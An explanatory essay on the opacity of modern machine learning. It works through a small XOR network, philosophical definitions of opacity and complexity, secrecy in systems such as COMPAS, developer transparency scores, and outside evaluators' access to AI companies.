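# Why modern AI systems are hard to understand: the sources of opacity in machine learning

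## What does it mean to call an AI system a black box?

Engineers call a device a black box when they can observe what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. The phrase is now often applied to modern artificial intelligence, especially neural networks, which are mathematical functions made up of many simple units. A network might take a photograph of a mole and return "probably melanoma". The answer is often correct, but if a doctor asks why the network gave it, the people who trained the network usually cannot tell her. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of the philosophical literature on the problem, Beisbart and Räz (2022) report that even computer scientists often do not understand why these networks succeed or what exactly they learn.

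The metaphor is slightly off, though, because the contents of many neural networks are public. Their developers publish every number inside them, and anyone with enough disk space can look. Knowing what these numbers are and where they come from helps explain why looking at them isn't enough to understand the network.

### Written programs and learned programs

A conventional program consists of rules that somebody wrote. In a program that calculates income tax, for example, somebody typed in the thresholds and rates. If the program calculates too much tax, a programmer can go through it line by line until she finds the mistake. Beisbart and Räz write that the creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions. In machine learning, the creators specify only how the program learns to make predictions.

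People use machine learning mostly for tasks where nobody knows how to write the rules. A dermatologist can recognise many melanomas, but she could not write rules that use the colour values of individual pixels to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole. So researchers collect thousands of photographs, attach the correct diagnosis to each one (its label), and run a procedure that searches for a function from photographs to diagnoses. This is supervised learning, and the resulting function is the model. Nobody has written a description of a melanoma into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

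A model is not hard to understand merely because it was learned from data. A decision tree is a model that applies a series of tests to the input, with each result leading to another test or to a prediction. Computers can learn decision trees from data, just as they can learn neural networks, yet Beisbart and Räz point out that people can follow how a small tree is built from its data and how it reaches its predictions. The opacity of neural networks must therefore come from something that small trees lack.

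### One rule in two forms

A lamp on a staircase has a switch at the bottom of the stairs and another at the top. The lamp is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. (Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR.) As a decision tree with four leaves, it reads:

- If the bottom switch is down and the top switch is down, the lamp is off.
- If the bottom switch is down and the top switch is up, the lamp is on.
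- If the bottom switch is up and the top switch is down, the lamp is on.
- If the bottom switch is up and the top switch is up, the lamp is off.

Anyone who can read can say why the lamp is on at a given moment, and what would turn it off.

A neural network can compute the same function. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Most commonly, this function leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them "weights". They stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, though nothing conceals them.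 A deep network is one with many layers.

The staircase lamp shows why the nonlinear step is necessary. In a plain weighted sum, raising the top switch would always push the output in the same direction. But raising that switch turns the lamp on if the bottom switch is down and off if the bottom switch is up. No choice of weights in a plain sum can do both, and stacking plain sums only produces another plain sum.

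Two hidden units with the nonlinear step are enough. Write *x*₁ for the bottom switch and *x*₂ for the top one, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, a set of lecture slides, reproduce the weights for the hidden layer from a standard textbook. With suitable output weights added, the network is:

- unit A = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
- unit B = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
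- output = A − 2B

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (off) |

The outputs match the tree in all four cases. Someone who opened the network's file would find nine parameters: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0. Together with the wiring diagram, these numbers determine everything the network does, but the file doesn't contain the table, the three formulas, or the rule "exactly one switch is up".

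In a case this small, she could work it out. Unit A counts the switches that are up. Unit B is above zero only when both are up, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. Working this out is a small example of interpretation, and it was easy because there were two units, four possible inputs and a known answer to check against.

Even here, she could not have worked out from the outputs alone what goes on inside. The parameters 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 give a different network, in which one hidden unit is active only when the bottom switch alone is up and the other only when the top switch alone is up. The output adds the two activations. This network also gets all four cases right, so testing those cases would not reveal that the two networks differ. But if the switches are replaced with dimmers and both are set halfway, at 0.5, the counting network returns 1, lamp fully on, while the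 other network returns 0, lamp off.

### Where the weights come from

Somebody chose the lamp network's weights by hand, knowing what the network was supposed to do. People could already do that in 1969, according to the university course text *Breaking Through*. But they lacked a broadly effective way to find the weights of a multi-layer network automatically, which modern training provides.

Training starts from initial weights that do not yet do anything useful, typically random ones. It also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. One common choice is the squared difference between the two. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search for the network with the lowest average loss on the training data. The usual method of search is gradient descent, which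 changes each weight *w* a little at a time by the rule

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss, and the fraction is its derivative, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight increases. The researchers set the learning rate η, a small number that controls the length of each step. The rule moves the weight in whichever direction reduces the loss.

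The lamp network can show one such step. Suppose the weight on unit B starts at −1 and all the other parameters already have their final values. The network gets three of the four cases right, but with both switches up it returns 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so the squared loss is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is −1 − 0.1 × 2 = −1.2. The output drops to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. Nine more steps on the same case bring the weight to about −1.89, and further steps bring it ever closer to −2, without anyone entering that value or needing to know that it would cancel a count.

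Real training adjusts all the weights together, repeatedly, on enormous numbers of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to get the derivative for every weight. When training ends, researchers try the model on a test set, which is data they held back from training. Stein and Raidl write that if the model predicts well on the test set, researchers accept it and usually put it to use. The test measures accuracy, so a model can pass without anyone having any idea how it arrives at its answers.

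A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from text in the same way. It is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The correct answer is whichever token came next in the original text, so the training text needs no separate labels. For each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions, again by slightly adjusting its weights.

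*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI in mathematics, stresses that the training procedure is transparent, since well-maintained code for it is publicly available and students in a first course often have to write backpropagation themselves. But philosophers call the trained model opaque, which for now can just mean that it is hard for people to understand.

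### The size of current models

The lamp network has nine parameters. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and was the first open model to reach that size (Kimi, 2026). K3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can download its parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second, without a break, would take about 89,000 years.

K3 doesn't use all of its weights at once. Much of the model consists of blocks of weights called experts, and for each token (a word or part of a word) it uses only 16 of 896 experts, plus some parts that every token passes through. Kimi's model card puts the number of parameters active for one token at 104 billion, spread over 93 layers. Reading out just those at one per second would still take about 3,300 years. Even Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4*, a smaller model with 119 billion parameters in total,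 would take about 3,800 years to read in full.

According to *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Lifeboat, a model with 200 billion parameters printed in 14-point type would fill 46 square miles of paper, roughly enough to cover San Francisco. K3 has fourteen times as many parameters.

A computer can read the whole file quickly, but the numbers would still be hard to interpret. After 89,000 years, the reader would have heard 2.8 trillion numbers like the −2 in the lamp network. Each has a definite effect on the output, but only in combination with the others, and none is labeled with its purpose.

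### Open to inspection and still not understood

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that deep neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense. One could in principle write out the entire function and check every multiplication. But the same paper finds the logic of a trained network "largely semantically unintelligible". In general, nobody can translate the formula into statements about moles, sentences or whatever else the network deals with, so that a person could see how the parts contribute to the output.

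Beisbart and Räz identify the same difficulty. Scientists may know all the parameters, but the units interact in such complex ways that scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to features that people recognise in the data. In the lamp example, the match was easy to see because unit B is active exactly when both switches are up. In a network that classifies moles, the counterpart would be a unit, or some pattern across units, that tracks an irregular border. Such a unit or pattern may exist, but finding it and showing that the diagnosis depends on it requires a research project.

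Such projects sometimes succeed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recount how researchers who inspected language networks unit by unit, around 2015, found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, though nobody had explicitly trained the networks to track them. So "black box" is an exaggeration if it suggests that nothing inside is visible. But Barez and colleagues also describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

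Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which people understand a model and its behaviour. The lamp's decision tree has a lot of it and Kimi K3 has little. A more exact definition would have to specify what understanding is and what people want to understand. The project page for the University of Bern's *Improving Interpretability* lists several unanswered questions: why deep networks work so well, what they learn, and how far their success extends. Answering one of these questions would not necessarily answer the others.

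The obstacles to understanding also vary. A company may keep a model's weights secret, or a person may have the weights but lack the mathematics to understand them. Even an expert with full access may find that the computation has too many steps to follow, or that the network stores what it has learned in a form that matches no human concept. Training may also have shaped the weights in ways that nobody can retrace. It makes sense to consider these obstacles separately because publishing the weights would help with the first but not the last.

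## What is opacity, and how does it differ from complexity?

Philosophers were debating the opacity of computer simulations before neural networks became common in science. A simulation calculates step by step how a system such as the atmosphere changes over time. Scientists choose the equations themselves, yet they often cannot say why the simulation produced a particular outcome. Philosophers now also apply the definitions from that debate to machine learning.

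### Knowing every step

In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called simulations opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of their steps. Five years later he gave a general definition, which Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, takes as a starting point. A process is opaque to a person at a certain time if she does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)

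In this sense, almost everything is opaque to somebody. A lift is opaque to a passenger who has never seen its wiring, though reading the manual might change that. To make a stronger claim about simulations, Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of its relevant elements.

How much stronger this is depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, point out that there is no logical contradiction in a human knowing every step of an enormous computation, so logical impossibility is the wrong standard. They propose asking what people can do with finite time, space and minds. Knowing every step of Kimi K3's computation is clearly impossible by that standard, since just reading out the parameters it uses for one token would take 3,300 years. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity,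 Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, sets a tighter deadline. He defines Humphreys opacity as the inability to follow the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in the time available to the person who has to decide, such as the few minutes a doctor has with a patient in the room.

Humphreys also described simulations as too fast for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. A large program is hard to follow because reading its log could take longer than a lifetime.

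Beisbart has two complaints about the definition, and the lamp network from the previous section illustrates both. The first is that Humphreys uses the word "know" without specifying which knowledge is missing when a process is opaque. When both switches are up, for example, knowing unit B could mean knowing that it exists, that its value is 1, that 1 is the correct value, or that B is active only when both switches are up.

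The other complaint concerns the phrase "relevant elements". If the elements are large, there are few of them and they are easy to know. Someone could treat the whole lamp network as a single element that turns two switch positions into a lamp state, and then it would not be opaque. If the elements are tiny, such as single additions, a big computation has too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, since scientists use plenty of instruments without knowing such details. The person's own interests can't settle what is relevant either, because then a process would stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

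### Checking every step

Durán and Formanek try to repair the definition. They treat a computation as a justification, meaning an argument from the inputs and assumptions to the result. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument, and knowing them means having access to them and being able to check them. A process is opaque to a person if she doesn't have access to all the steps and can't survey them.

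The idea of surveying comes from a dispute in mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, but they needed a computer to show that each of more than a thousand configurations had a certain property. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians could not survey this proof, because they could not check it by hand in any reasonable time. (Another philosopher, Paul Teller, answered that Appel and Haken did survey all the cases, using a computer to do it.)

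What a person can survey depends on what she already knows. Durán and Formanek give the example of a programmer who understands her processor's circuits and writes a machine code program that displays "hello world". The program isn't opaque to her, because she can justify every step. She may count a whole circuit as one step if she already knows how it works. A climate simulation has too many steps for anyone to justify each one, though Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still have good reasons to trust it.

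Beisbart agrees that this version avoids the problem of large and small elements, because nobody can check a whole simulation by hand, however finely it is divided. But he thinks the repaired definition merely restates a problem that simulation scientists have long called verification, which means making sure that a program solves its equations correctly. They know they can't do this by hand, so they run the program on problems whose solutions they already have.

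His more serious objection is that the definition makes one cause of opacity part of the word's meaning. People might be able to check every step and still find the outcome baffling.

### Susan

To show this, Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the vast number of computations in a simulation and has checked that all of them are correct. The simulation is not opaque to her by either of the earlier definitions.

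Suppose that at some step a variable *v* rises above 1, perhaps because one step earlier *v* was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. Susan knows these three facts, but she also knows millions of others about that earlier step, and she can't tell from her list that these three mattered. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. To find out, she would have to do something new, such as calculating the altered case or predicting it from close familiarity with the model.

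Creel makes a similar observation about neural networks. With a smaller network, a person can trace how every neuron responds to a new image and arrive at the correct classification. But they still won't know how much each neuron contributed, or why another network sorts the same images differently. Creel adds that tracing one input does not make the whole model transparent. The easiest path through a program might immediately produce an error message, and a person who had followed only that path would know very little about the program.

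Susan lacks understanding, so Beisbart starts again from the ordinary meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through or hard to understand. He defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. An application of a method is more opaque the harder it is for average scientists to know and understand why it gave a particular outcome. A method as a whole is as opaque as its typical applications. He assumes these scientists have built the simulation, know its variables and equations, and have just run it for the first time, so their difficulties don't come from a lack of training or from secret code.

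Opacity as a disposition is different from ignorance. A process isn't opaque just because somebody never looked at it and so doesn't understand it. Beisbart also doesn't require that understanding be impossible, since then nobody could ever overcome opacity.

His definition also allows for degrees of opacity, because people can understand something more or less well. San Pedro (2020) defends degrees too, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, but stays closer to Humphreys. Writers on machine learning seem to need degrees of opacity. For example, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* attributes "a high degree of epistemic opacity" to machine learning models because they have too many weights to monitor, but then quotes Humphreys's definition, under which a process is either opaque to a person or not.

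### Three ways to explain a rise in sea level

Beisbart tests his definition on HadCM3, a climate model developed by the British Met Office. In one study, the model predicted that the global average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart describes three kinds of answer to the question of why it produced this figure.

A physical explanation starts with the electrical state of the computer's hardware and applies the laws of physics until it reaches the final state, which somebody then translates into metres of sea level. A computational explanation starts with the first numbers in memory and follows the program's algorithm to the last ones. Both explanations contain too many details for anyone to know in full.

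A representational explanation describes the simulated Earth instead of the computer. It combines the state of the model's ocean and atmosphere in 1990 with the equations for how they change and influence each other, and assumes that the program solves these equations accurately enough. Scientists can know all of this because they chose the starting state and the equations, and verification gives them reason to trust the program. So they can know, at least in outline, why the model predicted 0.44 metres.

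Understanding is harder. Beisbart borrows an account from the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that someone who understands why something happened can also reason about similar cases. For a simulation, this means working out what the model would have predicted if its treatment of clouds had been slightly different, or what would have to change for the prediction to be 0.32 metres. Beisbart counts simulations as opaque because scientists cannot solve the equations on paper to find out, and an approximate calculation by hand would involve too many steps.

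Scientists can change the clouds and run the simulation again, as climate scientists often do, but Beisbart notes that this takes a great deal of computing time. According to a figure he cites, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one processor to simulate a single month, so simulating 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. Scientists get a feel for the model from many runs, but often only enough to say that rainfall will go up, without saying by how much. Beisbart leaves open whether a scientist together with her computer should count as the one who understands.

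### The explanation that a neural network lacks

When a network labels a photograph "probably melanoma", a physical explanation exists, but it is as useless as it was for the climate model. There is also a computational explanation, which for the lamp network fits on one line: with both switches up, A is 2, B is 1, and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. For a large network, it consists of billions of multiplications, and someone who had checked them all would be in Susan's position.

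The representational explanation is the one that scientists could know in the climate case, and for most networks they do not have it. Nobody gave the network equations about moles. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, a later paper, makes the contrast precise by writing out a network's prediction as an argument. Applied to the mole, it would go like this:

- The photograph has these pixel values.
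- Moles are such that the network's function turns the pixel values of a photograph into the correct diagnosis.
- Therefore this mole is probably a melanoma.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise amounts to saying that the network is right. An argument based on a weather simulation can use much more informative premises, including the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard laws of fluid motion, which scientists also use to explain many things besides the weather. Beisbart compares this with a group of networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, and the networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have beaten the conventional models. The networks may well contain something like the laws of fluid motion, but researchers would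 have to find them.

In 2023 Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and moons, searched for a formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart points out that the researchers had designed certain parts of the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's other laws. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out". An ordinary network trained to recognise moles has no part designed to represent irregular borders.

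*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) collects statements by scientists and commentators about the opacity of machine learning, which describe a range of difficulties, such as trouble predicting what a model will do. Beisbart asks whether Humphreys's kind of opacity causes these difficulties. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and causes some of these difficulties, but that there are other causes. One is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. For the climate model, the representational explanation provides such a description.

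The chapter leaves open whether "opacity" should be a general term for all the symptoms or whether philosophers should reserve it for the specific problem that best explains them. The general use is closer to how people talk, but the narrower one would be more informative if one problem does explain the symptoms better than the others.

A network usually produces a result within seconds, which makes it easier to study than a climate simulation in one respect. A doctor can darken the photograph, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. Beisbart's argument about computing time is therefore much weaker for networks. But each run shows the effect of only one alteration to one photograph, and there are more possible alterations than anyone could try. The doctor still has to guess which ones are worth trying, because she has no description of what the network responds to.

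### Several meanings of complexity

People often say that neural networks are opaque because they are complex, and sometimes use "opacity" and "complexity" as synonyms. "Complexity" also has several meanings.

Complexity can mean the number of parts in a system, such as K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine combine this with what they call format, the types of elements in a system and how they are related. Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest complete description of something, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity. The first million digits of π have a short description because a brief program can print them all, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A third meaning is the number of steps or amount of memory a computation needs. Complexity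 can also refer to a system's dynamics, the way its state develops over time, especially if small differences at the start grow into large ones later. Stein and Raidl connect this last kind of complexity with the difficulty of following how a network learns.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows that a system can be very simple in some of these senses and still be opaque. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

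When the game runs, a straight row of three living cells turns into a column, then back into a row, and keeps flipping forever. A row of four settles after two steps into a ring of six cells that never changes. A row of five turns into four separate bars that all keep flipping. A row of six grows, splits in two and dies out on the twelfth step.

Somebody who knows the rules perfectly and has watched the first three rows would have no way of guessing what happens to the fourth. Hills expects a person with understanding to be able to answer this kind of question about a slightly different case. Beisbart uses the Game of Life to argue against a definition that Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado published in 2017, which makes opacity depend on whether people can understand the representation of a system's states and the rules for getting from one to the next. In the Game of Life both are perfectly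 clear, but the outcomes are still hard to understand. The game does have complicated dynamics, however, so it doesn't show that a system can be opaque without being complex in any sense.

Complicated dynamics don't guarantee opacity either. One example is a procedure that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, drops whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.31415, the results are 0.1415, 0.415 and 0.15. Two numbers that differ only in the tenth decimal place will differ in the first after nine steps. The procedure is chaotic, because small differences grow tenfold at each step, but it is still easy to understand, because each step just deletes the first digit after the decimal point.

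A system can be large without being opaque. A telephone directory for a large city has a million entries and no description much shorter than itself, but anyone who asks why it gives a certain number for a certain name can find the answer on the page. A big company's payroll program may also have a million lines of code. If programmers have divided it into well-documented modules with clear tasks, an accountant who wants to know why someone's pay went down can find the module that calculates deductions and ignore the rest. The computer scientist Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, goes further and claims that well-designed software isn't opaque at all, and that opacity in simulations is a sign of bad engineering.

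That seems too optimistic. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering deliberately hides details, so that a programmer can use a module without thinking about its contents. But this can also hide mistakes. In Creel's example, cosmologists relied on two standard software packages and discovered coding errors only when one group ran the same calculation on both. They could still find and correct the errors because people had written the packages in pieces that others could read. Training, by contrast, does not divide a network's weights into pieces with documented tasks.

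### Opaque to whom?

A system's complexity, such as the number of parts it has, is the same for everyone, whereas its opacity depends on who is trying to understand it and what they want to know. Facchini and Termine give two examples. Most people consider a deep neural network less transparent than a set of written rules, but some scientists who study human vision think the reverse, because the network shows how something built roughly like a brain could recognise objects. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a network and a small decision tree equally opaque, because although she can read the tree easily, it tells her nothing about the mechanism in the cell.

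Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, adds that even if a researcher's interests stay the same, values other than knowledge help determine how much of a problem opacity is. Beisbart's definition leaves less room for variation because he specifies that the observer is an average scientist who has built the system and that the question is why this outcome arose. Researchers can therefore compare two methods, but his definition would count the decision tree as transparent even though the tree doesn't help the biologist.

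Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations, and that improving the observer would not remove it. Alvarado thinks philosophers have overlooked this kind of opacity because they have focused on the observer. The usual accounts blame a person's lack of skill, poor working practices or, in the case of Humphreys's essential opacity, human nature.

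The Game of Life may offer an example. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. This limit comes from the mathematics, so a faster or more careful person would face it too. If this counts as opacity, then Humphreys was wrong to attribute all essential opacity to the nature of the observer. The example is less of a problem for Beisbart, since something that is difficult for everyone is also difficult for average scientists, and his definition does not specify why it must be difficult. But Alvarado's claim about machine learning would need its own examples, because it seems that a better description or a cleverer reader could reduce the difficulties with the mole classifier.

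### Kinds of opacity

Several authors have divided opacity into kinds. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which a system can lack. A system has functional transparency if people can know which algorithm it follows, and structural transparency if they can know how the code carries out that algorithm. It has run transparency if they can know what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware involved. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody would find such an error by reading the program.

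The philosopher Florian Boge separates how a network arrives at its results from what it has learned. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes how an input leads to an output from how the training data produced the parameters. Facchini and Termine distinguish access opacity, which concerns the workings of the system, from semantic opacity, which concerns the meaning of the information inside it, and link opacity, which concerns what scientists can learn from the system about the part of the world they use it to study.

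| Author | Kind of opacity | What people cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Creel | lack of functional transparency | which algorithm the system follows |
| Creel | lack of structural transparency | how the code carries out the algorithm |
| Creel | lack of run transparency | what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data |
| Boge | how-opacity | how the network arrives at its results |
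| Boge | what-opacity | what the network has learned from its data |
| Søgaard | inference-opacity | why, in general, a certain input leads to a certain output |
| Søgaard | training-opacity | how the parameters came from the training data |
| Facchini and Termine | access opacity | how the system is built and how it works |
| Facchini and Termine | link opacity | which causes, mechanisms or laws lie behind the phenomenon that the system models |
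| Facchini and Termine | semantic opacity | what the information and inferences in the system mean |

Some of these kinds overlap loosely. Inference-opacity resembles a lack of functional transparency, if the algorithm in question is the one the network has learned. Creel notes that a machine learning system also has a learning algorithm, which people usually know well. Training-opacity is still possible, because someone can know the learning algorithm and be unable to say how millions of photographs led to a particular set of weights. In Creel's scheme, this would fit best as a lack of run transparency, with training as the run.

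Boge's what-opacity covers parts of both semantic and link opacity. A researcher might discover that a unit in the mole network responds to irregular borders, which would reduce semantic opacity, and still not know whether irregular borders are related to how melanomas develop. Facchini and Termine also use "inferential opacity" for a form of semantic opacity in which people can't make sense of the steps in a system's reasoning. This is narrower than Søgaard's inference-opacity.

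The schemes also differ in which observers they consider. Søgaard asks what experts can tell by inspecting a network, and Creel sets aside cases where a company hides its code or a user lacks the training to read it. Facchini and Termine, however, count secrecy and lack of expertise among the causes of access opacity. The same model can therefore be opaque to a member of the public in Facchini and Termine's sense and transparent to the engineers who built it in Creel's.

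## How much of the opacity is secrecy or lack of expertise?

*How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 article by the sociologist of technology Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three forms of opacity in the algorithms that filter spam, score loan applications and rank search results. Burrell separates them because each calls for a different remedy. The first is secrecy, since a company or government may deliberately hide how a system works. The second, which she calls technical illiteracy, arises because most people can't read code even when it is available. The third arises from learning algorithms themselves when they work at a useful scale, and it affects even people who have the code and can read it.

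Philosophers still use her division. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite it when explaining why they mostly ignore secrecy and concentrate on complexity, which affects all users equally. That makes sense for astronomers who share their code, but someone who wants to know why a bank or a chatbot gave a certain answer may face all three forms of opacity at once.

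### Digits and spam

Burrell illustrated the third form with two small systems whose workings she could inspect, so secrecy was not the obstacle. One was a neural network, tiny by today's standards, that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise a 7 might mention a horizontal bar and a diagonal line. Burrell's pictures of what each hidden unit was most sensitive to showed no obvious bars, loops or diagonals. The network had not divided the task into the steps a person would choose.

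Her other example was a spam filter. It treats an email as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and gives every word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in the email and marks it as spam if the total is high enough. Suppose "our" and "click" each add 0.5, "meeting" subtracts 0.4, and the filter rejects anything above 0.3. An email containing all three words scores 0.6 and goes to the spam folder, but without "click" it would score 0.1 and get through.

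Unlike the weights of the digit network, each of these numbers has a readable label, but Burrell argues that they still don't explain the decision as a person would. People recognise spam by its genre, such as the letter from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. The filter has no such category, only thousands of word weights, and some of the largest in Burrell's example belonged to ordinary words like "our" and "click".

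The digit network is more opaque than the filter, though. Anyone with the filter's list of weights can work out what would happen if the sender deleted a word, and Beisbart, following Hills, treats the ability to answer such questions as a mark of understanding. But the filter doesn't provide a reason that would make sense to a reader of the email. With the digit network, people have trouble even saying what the parts respond to.

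### A simple system that outsiders cannot inspect

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, call it a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation indicates that it isn't too complex for people to understand. So a defendant may be unable to find out how the program arrived at her score, even though someone at the company that owns it could probably tell her.

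Publishing the formula would remove most of this opacity. If it turned out to be a weighted sum of the defendant's answers to a questionnaire, her lawyer could recalculate the score, find the answer that raised it most, and check whether a clerk had entered that answer correctly. The defendant might lack the expertise to do this herself, but she could hire someone who has it, roughly as people do with tax law and medicine.

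In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls this kind of case "shallow opacity". His example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons. He reserves "standard opacity" for systems that the experts can't explain either. European data protection law provides a right to explanation, though Müller notes that its extent is disputed. Such a right could force a bank to disclose the reasons it has, but it wouldn't help if nobody at the bank knew them.

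The two situations look the same to the customer. Secrecy also makes it hard to find out which one she is in, because outsiders must rely on what the owner of a closed system has chosen to document to judge whether it is simple.

### What the leading developers disclose

COMPAS is a fairly small program with one purpose. The developers of large language models also keep a lot to themselves. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, which cover such things as where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used and how people use the finished model. (Foundation models are large models that serve as the basis for many applications.)

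| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored IBM highest, at 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney lowest, at 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

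The drop from 58 to 41 partly reflects stricter marking, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%. The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and their developers have since released several newer ones.

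The index measures what companies disclose, and a company can't disclose an explanation it doesn't have. IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can learn a great deal about how IBM built its model Granite 3.3, but it doesn't show that anyone at IBM can explain why Granite gives a particular answer.

Some of the undisclosed information would help to explain a model's answers, however. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses to evaluate its model. If a test question was in the training data, the model may have got it right by reproducing a memorised answer. When the data are secret, only the developer can check this explanation.

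### Letting a few outsiders in

Companies have begun to show selected outsiders some of what they keep from the public. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, until recently outside evaluators mostly tested the most advanced models through external interfaces before release. They could send inputs and study the outputs but couldn't see much of how the company trained, monitored or used the model internally.

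In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't simply publish the information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

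The arrangement leaves some secrecy in place. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, including information about the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's staff may therefore learn details of how a model is built that readers of their reports will not see.

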